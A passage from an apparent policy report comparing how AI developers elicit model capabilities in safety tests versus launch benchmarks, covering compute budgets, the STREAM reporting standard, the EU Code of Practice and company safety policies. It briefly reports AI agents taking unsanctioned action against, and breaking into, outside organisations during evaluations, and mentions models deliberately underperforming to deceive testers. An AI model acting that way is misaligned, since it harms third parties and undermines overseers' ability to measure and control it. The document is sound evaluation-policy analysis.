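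Twelve failures are still consistent with a success rate of up to about 22%, and more compute might have changed Sol's result. But a jump from none to almost all is far larger than the gains AISI usually sees from a bigger budget. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected the network to hold out "for a lot longer". Generous settings reduce the risk of underestimating the current model, but a developer still can't tell from them how long its conclusion will hold.

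### The largest demonstrations of 2026

AI developers have used far more compute to show what their models can do in mathematics than in cyber safety tests. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that had been open for about 90 years. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes about 10,000 agents that worked in parallel and shared their results. They reached the solution 88 hours after the first agents started and used about 130 billion output tokens.

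The agents ran on an internal model that OpenAI considered significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. Staff assigned different versions of the problem to different groups of agents, encouraged them to try different approaches and used an AI tool to pass the best ideas between groups. Staff also gave the agents a solution to a related problem, which nearly 100 other agents had found in about 50 hours.

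In the same month, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians had known a proof since 1995, so the task was to rewrite it in enough detail for a computer to verify every step. Dozens of agents did this in 11 days, using about 6 billion output tokens.

Anthropic's first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped cooperating well. The agents succeeded after Anthropic moved them to a platform that recorded which statements were still unproved and which were ready to work on. A team of agents may therefore fail a safety test only because it is badly organised.

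By November, a team of agents no longer needed that platform. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours with ordinary programming tools and a shared database. They used a third as many output tokens as before, and no researcher directed them. However, they had a head start that included a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 results from the first project. Anthropic used the achievement to promote the model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which lists a 30-hour proof of the theorem among the things the models did before release.

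| Effort | Agents | Time | Tokens | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt at an AISI hacking challenge | 1 | Not given | Up to 50 million, input included | $10 on average |
| One attempt at AISI's corporate network | 1 | Not given | Up to 100 million, input included | Not given |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, September | Dozens | 11 days | 6 billion, output only | Not given |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, November | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | 2 billion, output only | $80,000, output only |
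| Navier–Stokes | About 10,000 | 88 hours | 130 billion, output only | Millions of dollars |

The $80,000 is the cost of 2 billion output tokens at Fable 5.2's launch price of $40 per million. It leaves out input tokens, which could add a lot. OpenAI executives said the Navier–Stokes effort cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, calculated that the 300 billion output tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At the same rate, the tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost about $6.5 million.

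Published dangerous capability tests with stated budgets allow far fewer tokens than this. The Navier–Stokes agents used about 1,300 times AISI's limit for one attempt at the corporate network, and the true ratio is larger because AISI's limit also counts input tokens. Five attempts at each of AISI's full set of 71 hacking challenges could use up to about 18 billion tokens in total, but these are 355 separate attempts, and the agents can't build on one another's work. In biology, Anthropic allowed Claude Opus 5 only one or two million tokens per attempt.

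VulnLMP is the most similar in design because it ran many lines of work in parallel for days. OpenAI may have used more compute on it than AISI used on any test, but OpenAI didn't publish a figure, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it used a dozen agents or thousands.

### Whether safety tests should match that scale

The main argument for larger tests is that some of the people and organisations that thresholds are meant to guard against could afford to use AI on the same scale. A few million dollars is a modest sum for a government, and many more people could afford a smaller team of agents. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler for about $20,000. Anthropic staff completed a smaller mathematical project in three days with three ordinary consumer subscriptions.

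AISI's finding about task length supports the same conclusion. Serious attacks and research projects often take weeks. If a week of human work takes a model billions of tokens, a test limited to 100 million tokens can't show whether the model can do that work.

Running every test this way would be expensive and might show little. At $10 per attempt, all 355 attempts at AISI's hacking challenges would cost about $3,600, while an effort like the Navier–Stokes one would cost hundreds of times as much and produce a single result. Using many agents helps most when a task splits into parts and a computer can check each part, as in mathematics. McFadyen and colleagues found that spreading a fixed budget over several shorter attempts helped least on tasks where the model works in a lasting environment, such as a computer it gradually changes. However, they tested separate attempts, not agents that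 cooperate.

Attackers also face obstacles that OpenAI's mathematicians did not. The Navier–Stokes agents ran on a model that nobody outside the company could use. OpenAI monitors accounts on its public services, where it would likely notice ten thousand agents searching for software flaws, and it tries to block such large-scale automated searches unless it has approved the customer.

This protection doesn't apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download. *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* reports that one of these, Kimi K3, had completed AISI's corporate network test once in ten attempts by July 2026. AISI estimates that recent open-weight models are four to seven months behind the leading closed models at hacking. Users of open-weight models can run as many agents as they can pay for, without a company monitoring them. Developers of these models therefore have the strongest reason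 to test with large teams of agents.

A large test can be dangerous in itself. AISI disclosed that AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine hacking evaluation in 2026. Thousands of agents would be harder to supervise. Anthropic's 1,000-agent experiment shows one way to contain them. Each agent worked on its own virtual machine without internet access, and a classifier checked every command before it ran. But those agents were proving a theorem, and agents told to break into systems would put much more strain on the same controls.

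A sensible compromise is to save the largest runs for rule-out claims about well-funded attackers or about the developer's own use of a model. Developers could use smaller runs to check whether scores are still rising, then run a large team on a few of the hardest tasks. AISI is working on ways to forecast the results of large runs from small ones, which would reduce the cost further. Nobody has yet shown that the steady gain per doubling continues for the roughly ten doublings between AISI's largest limit and the Navier–Stokes effort.

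For OpenAI's flagship models, the need for larger tests is now greatest outside cybersecurity, because a Critical rating in cybersecurity leaves no higher threshold to rule out. In the GPT-6.2 card, OpenAI still lists separate tests for the Critical level in biology and the High level in AI self-improvement. Cost and access justify a small test least in self-improvement, because OpenAI has already run thousands of agents on its own research problems.

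## What model reports disclose about their test settings

Anthropic published how it counted attempts in each of its two SWE-bench results for Claude 4, so outsiders could compare them. They couldn't do the same for GPT-5.5, because OpenAI gave no token limits for its own hacking tests. Epoch AI, an independent tester, runs into the same problem. When its score on a benchmark differs from someone else's, it suspects the settings. But other testers often don't report their prompt or temperature (which controls how random a model's word choices are), so Epoch can't tell exactly what caused the difference.

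In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (August 2025) proposed a standard for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities, after consulting 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society. They called it version 1 and thought it would be fairly easy to extend to hacking and AI self-improvement.

### The STREAM criteria

| Category | Criteria | What the developer has to report |
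|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger a test relates to, the scores that would rule a capability in or out, and a sample question |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number and type of questions, the source of the answer key, and how people or models graded the answers |
| Elicitation | 3 | The version tested, its safeguards, and the techniques used to bring out its ability |
| Performance | 3 | Scores, margins of error, and results under other conditions |
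| Baseline | 5 | How human experts did, or another point of comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it, and how long staff had to consider the results |

A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. It gets half a point for including everything in a specified minimum, and a full point for also including all or most of a longer list. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report good enough for independent scrutiny only if it earns a full point on every criterion.

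That strict rule is sensible, because a developer could get a high total score despite reporting poorly on elicitation. Normally at most 23 of the 28 criteria apply to one test, because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading. A developer that disclosed nothing about elicitation could still meet 20 of them.

STREAM grades the reporting of a test, not the test itself, so a test with weak elicitation can get full marks if the developer describes it fully. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the grades to judge whether a model is safe. Only information in the model report counts, which excludes settings published only in a launch announcement. No criterion requires the developer to compare the settings it used for dangerous capability tests with those it used for launch benchmarks.

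### What counts as full detail on elicitation

| Criterion | Minimum | Further details for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Which tested versions match the released model, if any, and which had full or reduced safeguards | If none matches, an estimate of how its capability differs from the released model's |
| Safeguards | Which safeguards were active, and whether testers tried to get round them or used a version without them | How hard the testers tried, or why they didn't, and how far refusals affected the result |
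| Techniques | How testers prompted the model, how they sampled answers, and whether they used tools, a scaffold or fine-tuning | How they designed the prompts, with examples; details of the tools, scaffold and any fine-tuning data; limits on time or tokens; temperature |

The version criterion addresses the fault in OpenAI's original o1 card, which called the tested model only "near-final". But meeting it might not have told readers much more than OpenAI's later correction did, because McCaslin and colleagues accept a brief qualitative estimate of the difference between versions, and OpenAI's statement that the later improvements were "incremental" is arguably one. Their other suggestion, that developers run both versions on a benchmark neither has maxed out and publish the difference, is more useful.

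Under the safeguards criterion, a developer might report how many questions the model refused. Separate counts of refusals and partial answers for GPT-6 Astra would have shown how much each contributed to the gap between the model's two biology scores.

A report can earn the full point on the techniques criterion without stating its token limit, which is the detail this comparison most needs. Token limits are only on the longer list, and a developer has to supply only "most" of that list. They ought to be part of the minimum, since AISI found that higher limits let models complete much longer hacking tasks.

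Labels for sampling methods can also mislead. In STREAM's example answer for this criterion, the testers generate five responses to each question and keep "the highest-scoring response". If the test's own grade determines which response scores highest, this is in effect pass@5. Anthropic's high-compute method for Claude 4 instead selects a response without using the answer key. A developer could call either method "best-of-5" and meet STREAM's minimum requirement, but the first usually gives a higher score.

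For full credit on one criterion in the performance category, the developer has to confirm whether the report includes the highest score it obtained under any test condition. This requirement would expose a developer that ran a strong setting and published only a weaker one, but not one that never tried the strong setting on its safety test.

The same criterion requires reports to include results from any major variations in the test conditions. McCaslin and colleagues don't usually count a change of sampling method as major. This seems a mistake, because allowing several attempts raised Google DeepMind's score on an AI research test almost fivefold.

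In their example of good practice, an invented model scores 47.3% under standard conditions, 52.6% with extra scaffolding, and 63.7% with extra scaffolding, a larger resource limit and the best of five attempts. In another invented example, a score below 60% is strong evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If that threshold applied here, the standard result would support a claim that the model lacks the ability, but the best result would not. The last step changes the resource limit and the number of attempts together, so readers can't tell how much each contributed to the 11-point increase.

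Developers also have to predict how much improvements in elicitation might raise the model's performance over the next three to six months, or the next 12 to 24 months if they publish the weights. Unlike a list of settings, this prediction shows whether a model below a threshold is likely to stay below it.

### The October 2025 audit

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) uses STREAM to grade OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti had all helped to write STREAM. The companies published their reports before it existed.

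For most tests, two of the three reviewers graded each criterion separately and wrote down their reasons. All three then met to settle disagreements, by majority vote if necessary. Only one reviewer did the first round for Gemini. The reviewers sent the draft grades to the companies' safety teams and considered their objections before finishing.

The grades varied between companies and between tests in the same report. OpenAI at least partly satisfied 11 of 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA, a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23 and Google's was 5 of 19.

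OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all used versions of the same virology test. Only Google published labelled margins of error for it, but unlike the other two, Google did not give human experts' scores for comparison. Its chart compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which made the results look much less striking. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores to the chart, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the others. The added comparison is not quite fair on the virology test because the experts had taken a harder version.

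Reed and colleagues took the best example of each criterion from any of the three reports and counted 16 of 23 criteria as at least partly satisfied, eight of them fully. The companies could therefore improve their reports a good deal by copying one another.

No report satisfied any of the other seven criteria, even partly. Reed and colleagues single out three of these: sample questions, full details of elicitation, and a statement of what evidence would have led to a different conclusion. None of the companies, then, can have supplied even the minimum on elicitation for any test. Anthropic's lists of techniques evidently didn't answer all the basic questions for any particular test, although they seemed thorough.

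The audit covers only part of the evidence behind each safety decision. It leaves out red teaming and human trials, in which people attempt a task with and without the model. This kind of work can affect a rating, as it did for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, so a low grade for benchmark reporting doesn't show that a company's overall conclusion lacked support.

Reed and colleagues also didn't compare the safety tests with launch benchmarks, so the audit can't show whether elicitation was weaker in the safety tests.

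The sample probably makes the industry look better than it was, because it consists of unusually detailed reports. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of the advocacy group's assessment of AI companies, describes what else developers were publishing that summer. It reports that Meta mentioned expert-designed tests and red teaming but gave minimal details and no numbers.

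### One safety test and one launch score for o3

OpenAI gave o3 a virology test and reported its score on GPQA Diamond at launch. The two tests are reasonable to compare because both consist of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The table shows what OpenAI disclosed about each.

| Setting | Virology test, system card | GPQA Diamond, launch |
|---|---|---|
| o3's score | 59% | 83.3% |
| Version | Launch candidates in the final round of automated tests | o3, checkpoint not named |
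| Answer format | Choose one option | Choose one option |
| Effort and token limit | Incomplete | High effort; token limit missing |
| Prompt, sampling, tools and scaffold | Incomplete | No tools; the rest missing |
| Margin of error | Missing | Missing |
| Sample question | Missing | Questions are public |

Some entries are marked "incomplete" because the audit found no full account of elicitation for any test. The effort level comes from OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini*, which states that all the models ran at high reasoning effort. A later OpenAI chart labels the 83.3% as a result without tools.

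Because of these gaps, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether elicitation was stronger, weaker or the same in the launch test as in the virology test. Outsiders can rerun GPQA Diamond, as Epoch AI has done with many models. The virology result is harder to repeat exactly because OpenAI used an early set of questions that differs slightly from the final version.

The answer format was the only virology setting that OpenAI stated clearly. When the models had to choose one option per question, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, which suggested no progress. After the o3 card came out, SecureBio, which created the test, recommended a harder format in which the model has to pick every correct option. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format had probably hidden a real improvement. Because OpenAI had disclosed its format, Reed and colleagues could find the likely reason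 the results differed.

OpenAI gave more detail about some of its other launch scores. It reported that o3 with tools scored 98.4% on the 2025 AIME mathematics exam with a single attempt and 100% by consensus over eight attempts, so readers can see how much the extra attempts added.

For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI disclosed that it had used only the 477 of 500 problems it had validated on its own systems. Because OpenAI published the number, readers can work out how much the omission could matter. If o3 would have failed all 23 omitted problems, a score of 70% on the subset would fall to about 67% on the full set.

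### Reasons for withholding details

Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may leave out elicitation details because they could help attackers or have commercial value. Developers may also keep test questions private so that future models don't learn the answers in training. McCaslin and colleagues also mention time pressure, as companies often write these reports in a hurry before a launch.

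Security is a strong reason to withhold a prompt that bypasses a model's safeguards, but a much weaker reason to withhold a token limit or number of attempts. Anthropic published both settings for its biology tests of Claude Opus 5 without any obvious danger. Commercial interests may justify keeping a scaffold's code secret, but a short description reveals little. Anthropic described the two tools in its Claude 4 scaffold when advertising the model.

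STREAM allows third-party attestation for details that are too sensitive to publish. The developer shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and the report includes that body's statement about what it saw. For elicitation, the body would confirm that the developer's methods were rigorous. Reed and colleagues gave credit for attested details in their audit, but no company met the elicitation criterion.

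An attestation has to cover the developer's own test. In the o3 card, OpenAI reports that it gave the US and UK government institutes early access to test the model's abilities, including in biology and hacking. Such access produces separate evidence about the model, but readers can't tell from it whether the institutes checked the prompts or token limits in OpenAI's tests.

SecureBio published its own assessment of GPT-5.5 in 2026. It disclosed that it had only about a week, from 2 to 9 April, to test two pre-release checkpoints, and that OpenAI's biological content filter was switched off. These details help readers judge SecureBio's results, but they don't fill the gaps in OpenAI's description of its own tests.

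Readers also need to know how independent the outside body is. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that evaluation reports identify the auditor, the resources it could use, and how others reviewed its work. SecureBio follows published principles on independence and transparency that expand on AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

### Comparisons of reports since the audit

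Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, and some later reports support this. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute noted a system card that described the working environment for hacking tests, including a terminal, a code editor and standard attack tools. Later, OpenAI reported effort curves for GPT-5.6, and Anthropic's Opus 5 card gave token limits and numbers of attempts.

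Public bodies have also begun to issue guidance. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, recommends that evaluators state the purpose of a test and document its metrics, data and procedure. The US standards agency NIST invited comments until 31 March 2026 on draft practices for automated benchmark tests. Neither document creates a legal duty to report.

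The 2026 reports are still hard to compare. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) describes an attempt by the newsletter Free Systems to condense the evidence on each model to the size of a trading card. The newsletter collected 22 model and system cards, along with launch pages and evaluation reports, about 476,000 words in all. Even when two developers reported the same benchmark, they often used different versions, tools, reasoning effort, scaffolds or tasks.

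Their project compares developers with one another. It doesn't measure whether each developer used stronger settings at launch than in its safety tests, but the same differences would make that harder to measure too. Longer documents haven't solved the problem. Most of the settings in STREAM's elicitation criteria would fit in a few lines per test, and a reader may miss them in a document of tens of thousands of words.

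*A reporting layer*, an online tool from the AI evaluation research group EvalEval, found that 78% of the benchmark results in a large collection leave out at least one relevant detail of the set-up. The most common omissions are output length (77%) and decoding settings such as temperature (76%). These figures cover benchmarks of all kinds and mostly describe reporting by outsiders, because developers supplied only 8% of the scores.

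EvalEval also found that results diverged when the set-up varied in 17% of the groups it could check (475 of 2,761). An undisclosed setting may therefore make little difference in most cases. But the known large gaps, such as the one in the Naptime rerun of Meta's hacking tests, involved changes to tools, reasoning and attempts, which are often much bigger than a change in temperature, so developers should disclose those settings first.

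## Rules proposed to keep the two kinds of testing consistent

Full disclosure would let outsiders spot a weak safety test, but it wouldn't stop a developer from running one. Other rules would change the test itself, and the most detailed are in the safety chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025).

| Rule | What the developer has to do | Main source | Binding? |
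|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose both sets of settings | Publish the version, compute, tools, attempts and scoring rule behind each launch score and each safety score | STREAM, for safety tests only | No |
| Use the advertised settings | Test for danger with settings at least as strong as those behind the scores it advertises | No explicit proposal | No |
| Calibrate the scaffold | Show on a public benchmark that the safety team's scaffold performs well | Stein-Perlman | No |
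| Match attackers | Elicit as well as a realistic attacker could | EU Code | Through the AI Act |
| Match users | Test with the tools and scaffolds that users will have | EU Code | Through the AI Act |
| Rerun or explain | Repeat the tests for a stronger mode, or state why the old results still apply | EU Code for rerunning, Brundage for explaining | Rerunning only, through the AI Act |
| Keep a margin | Allow for under-elicitation when comparing a result with a threshold | EU Code | Through the AI Act |

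The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, obliges developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them and reduce severe risks. The Code of Practice describes one way to do this, but developers can comply in other ways, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Code's lead drafters call it a "voluntary tool" in a statement accompanying the Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, and they expected the duties on severe risks to apply to only 5 to 15 companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025, and Meta refused.

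### The EU Code's terms on elicitation

Signatories to the Code agree to test with "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". They must minimise the risks of under-elicitation and of the model deceiving its testers, for example by deliberately doing badly. The Code lists settings they might adjust, including test-time compute, scaffolds, tools, prompts and fine-tuning. At a minimum, they must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in each scenario and "match the expected use context".

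The demands of the first requirement depend on the attacker. The UK's AI Security Institute says that misuse actors vary widely in technical skill, knowledge of the field and access to computing power. METR (2024) notes in its elicitation guidelines that someone might steal a model and fine-tune it, and that the users of a popular model may try many different approaches.

The Code doesn't specify the amount of resources a tester has to match. But its rules on protecting models from theft define one kind of attacker as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. At AISI's average cost of $10 per hacking attempt, $1 million would pay for 100,000 attempts. OpenAI allowed 16 attempts at each simulated network when it tested GPT-5.5. Testers don't have to spend $1 million, but they need some estimate of how much more the model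 could do with the extra attempts.

The second requirement covers tools and scaffolds that the developer plans or is considering for the model. It also covers those already used with similar models, unless the developer can rule out a similar use. This seems to include parallel modes such as OpenAI's Pro modes and Google's Deep Think. A developer that sells such a mode would struggle to argue that tests without it matched the expected use.

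Anthropic's high-compute method for Claude 4 is a harder case because customers couldn't buy it. The requirement to use state-of-the-art elicitation might still apply, since the Code defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, which goes beyond best practice. A developer that has just used a better method to advertise a model can hardly claim that the weaker method in its safety tests is at the forefront. A launch score could therefore be evidence that a safety test didn't meet the requirement, although the Code does not mention launch scores.

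As an exception, signatories may use a less advanced method if it can "conclusively" rule out the risk. This is sensible for a small model that fails even the easiest tests. For a leading model, the exception depends on whether evaluations can establish an upper bound, which is disputed. If Barnett and Thiergart are right that they can't, a developer could rarely use the exception on the basis of test scores alone.

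Signatories must also keep a safety margin that accounts for under-elicitation and possible improvements after the test. The Code does not set the size of this margin, so each developer has to justify its own. The best way to justify it is to measure the gain from stronger settings. On the hard SWE-bench problems, the possible gain from parallel attempts was about as large as Claude Opus 4's margin, so only a high-compute run could have shown whether that margin was large enough.

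If more inference compute or new tools materially change what a model can do, the developer must update its report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. When the change is deliberate, the developer must finish the update and the underlying risk assessment before release. It can reuse parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate, so the Code allows proxy results if the developer can justify them. Google published its safety results for the February 2026 Deep Think upgrade only after release. This would not necessarily breach the Code, because Google could have sent the results to the AI Office earlier.

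A model can also skip much of the testing if it is "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already assessed. Its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks must be no higher than the older model's, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. This exemption gives developers a reason to run those benchmarks at weak settings, which is presumably why the Code applies its general standard for evaluations to them too.

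The Code's reporting terms would let the regulator make many comparisons. The developer has to tell the AI Office how it elicited the model's capabilities and scored the results in each relevant test, how scores differed between versions and settings, and what resources its testers had. It also has to supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test. The public gets at most a summary, without sensitive commercial information. The developer does not have to list the settings of its launch benchmarks unless those results help to explain a severe risk.

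Testers must have enough computing power for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations, and its terms on time also apply to outside testers. SecureBio had about a week with GPT-5.5, though its tests were probably ready to run.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on developers took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman said on 11 September that it could also recall a model in extreme cases.

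The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of the most advanced models received additional questions about their duty to assess and reduce severe risks, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers. Mätzler describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative.

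The EU AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had broken into outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing a Euronews report, lists security, external evaluation and monitoring of use among the topics. The Office had found the companies' voluntarily supplied documents insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers these incidents.

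None of these reports describes a finding about weak elicitation. Such a finding would take technical work, because the regulator would have to show that better settings were available and would have mattered. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff just before enforcement began. The Code's lead drafters had recommended increasing the AI Safety unit to 100.

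### What the companies promise

In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI made a promise close to the advertised-settings rule. It committed to approximating everything that the attackers it worries about could get out of a model, including by using the most capable system settings, a version of the model that rarely refuses and the best available scaffolds. It also said it would treat any single round of elicitation as a lower bound.

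Taken literally, the policy's reference to the most capable settings would include Pro, but OpenAI usually relies on the ordinary mode's results. That may be a reasonable way to save effort, though it is less than OpenAI appears to promise in the policy.

In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to test models without safety training and to consider what a realistic attacker could add with scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompts. It admitted that year that some of its own evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as best-of-n or step-by-step reasoning, though it thought the effect was small.

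Google DeepMind makes a milder commitment in its 2025 framework, where it aims to test a model with suitable scaffolding so that the tests also cover the systems people are likely to build with the model. It uses alert thresholds as a safety margin. These versions of the three policies don't mention the settings used to produce launch scores.

In December 2025, researchers at the risk-management nonprofit SaferAI graded 12 companies' policies on 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. One criterion is whether a company justifies why it considers its elicitation thorough enough to match what attackers could do. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the industry's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

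These scores cover whole policies, so a low one doesn't show that a company's elicitation is poor. The researchers graded what companies had promised in writing, which may be more or less than what the companies do. But their main criticism, which applies directly to elicitation, is that many commitments contain phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" that make it hard to tell whether a company has kept them.

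The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the Code's terms with what eight developers had reported by November 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all described several techniques. Google, for example, reported AI research runs in two formats, 43 runs of 45 minutes and 16 runs of two hours, each totaling about 32 hours. OpenAI wrote that it used scaffolding and special training "where relevant" but did not specify for which tests. For Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, every entry is "Not Mentioned".

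### Whether California's law reaches a mismatch

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turns some of these promises into legal duties. Large developers must publish a safety framework and face fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. The SaferAI researchers note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. The law also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith.

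Using different settings for launch and safety tests probably isn't illegal in itself, especially if the developer discloses both. A developer would be in more trouble if it falsely claimed to have used its strongest settings. The clearest case would be publishing a low score to show that a model was safe while withholding a much higher one from a better run. No case documented so far fits that description. Even the GPT-5.5 Pro result missing from OpenAI's chart appeared in the text of the card.

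A precise promise also creates more legal risk than a vague one. Outsiders can easily check whether a company kept a promise to test every mode it sells, while almost any test would satisfy a promise of "appropriate" elicitation. A law that punishes broken promises should therefore also set a minimum for what companies must promise, or it will encourage them to be vague.

### Calibrating the scaffold on a public benchmark

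Stein-Perlman proposed in 2024 that developers publish enough detail about their scaffolds for outsiders to judge their quality. A developer that wants to keep its scaffold secret could instead demonstrate its quality by running the same model in the best relevant open-source scaffold and comparing the results, or by running its own scaffold on a benchmark such as SWE-bench, for which other people's scores are available.

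Stein-Perlman also suggested that the team testing for dangerous capabilities might run some general benchmarks too. If, for example, the launch team gets 72% on SWE-bench and the safety team gets 55% with the same model, something is wrong with the safety team's set-up, and its low scores on hacking tests deserve less trust. If both teams get 72%, there is some reason to believe the safety team can get good work out of the model.

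This check takes little effort, and the developer doesn't have to reveal any dangerous questions or secret code. It would probably have been useful for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's description of its elicitation for autonomy tests sounded thorough, but the company's RE-Bench score for the previous model was less than half of METR's. A calibration run on a public benchmark might have shown whether the scaffold caused the gap.

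A good result on software would be weaker evidence about other fields, because a scaffold can fix bugs well and still lack the debugger that helped so much in the Naptime tests, or the specialist databases a biologist would use.

Calibrating on software can also fail to reveal that a token limit is too low, because McFadyen and colleagues found that extra tokens help far more in hacking than on SWE-Bench Pro. A safety team with a 16-million-token limit could match the launch team's software score and still badly underestimate the model's hacking ability. To avoid this, the developer would need to calibrate on a benchmark where extra tokens raise scores substantially.

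The benchmark also has to be hard enough to show differences between scaffolds. Claude Opus 5 scored 96.0% on SWE-bench Verified, so a mediocre scaffold might do nearly as well on it as an excellent one.

One reader thought Stein-Perlman's wider list of good practices was too lenient because it treated fine-tuning on similar tasks as a bonus. Researchers routinely fine-tune a model to find the best it can do on a task. The objection is strongest for open-weight models, which anyone can fine-tune. Testing with a calibrated scaffold would not show how much fine-tuning could improve a model's performance.

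### Reporting results before and after safeguards

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different inconsistency. Some companies tested their models for dangerous knowledge without safeguards, others tested how often the finished product refused, and few reported both. The paper recommends that companies disclose both results to approved government bodies, and at least some of the information to the public.

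They illustrated the point with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions. They chose questions harmless enough for models to answer because they didn't have access to versions without safeguards. They then had GPT-4o rewrite these as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe.

| Model | Accuracy on the chemistry questions | Share of dangerous requests it complied with |
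|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

GPT-4o and o1 look equally risky if only knowledge is tested, and a test of refusals alone makes o1 look no worse than the two models that knew less. A regulator with both results could see that OpenAI needed to strengthen GPT-4o's refusals and protect o1 against theft and fine-tuning. The figures are only a demonstration, and *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a summary of the proposal, describes the example's cut-off scores as arbitrary.

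Bowen and colleagues defend testing whether a model refuses dangerous requests even when it has no dangerous knowledge. To the objection that a developer needs only one good argument for safety, they answer that refusal tests show whether the safeguards will work on a later, more dangerous model. That is a good reason to run the tests, but it doesn't strengthen a rule-out claim, which depends on the result without safeguards. Another objection is that a version without safeguards is dangerous to keep, and they think strict access controls can deal with this.

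The rule would prevent refusals from being mistaken for inability. It would have been useful for GPT-6 Astra's hands-on biology questions, where the score depended heavily on how OpenAI counted refusals and partial answers. It would not address tests run with low compute, few attempts or an early checkpoint. Bowen and colleagues praise the o1 system card as a valuable precedent, although OpenAI ran its dangerous capability tests on a weaker checkpoint than the one it released.

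The EU Code goes further by requiring signatories to compare the risk when safeguards are in place to the risk "with the model fully elicited". Full elicitation includes removing refusals, using better scaffolds and adding compute.

### Tying safety tests to the advertised settings

No published proposal seems to state the advertised-settings rule explicitly, though OpenAI's 2025 promise to use its most capable settings comes close. AISI has called for shared elicitation practices across the AI safety, security and wider capabilities communities, which would make the two kinds of testing more alike without requiring either to match the other. A reader of Stein-Perlman's 2025 post suggested treating a high score on an advertised test as evidence of the corresponding danger, but that suggestion does not cover settings.

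A workable rule might require developers to run any test that supports a rule-out claim with settings at least as strong as those behind the model's best advertised scores, or to explain why such settings could not change the conclusion. The rule's effects would have varied widely across the cases documented so far.

| Model and test | Setting behind an advertised score | Setting in the safety test | Effect of the rule |
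|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B, hacking agent | Step-by-step reasoning | Not tried | A cheap rerun |
| Claude Opus 4, hard SWE-bench problems | Several attempts, with a model choosing one | Average of ten single attempts | A new score, possibly above the threshold |
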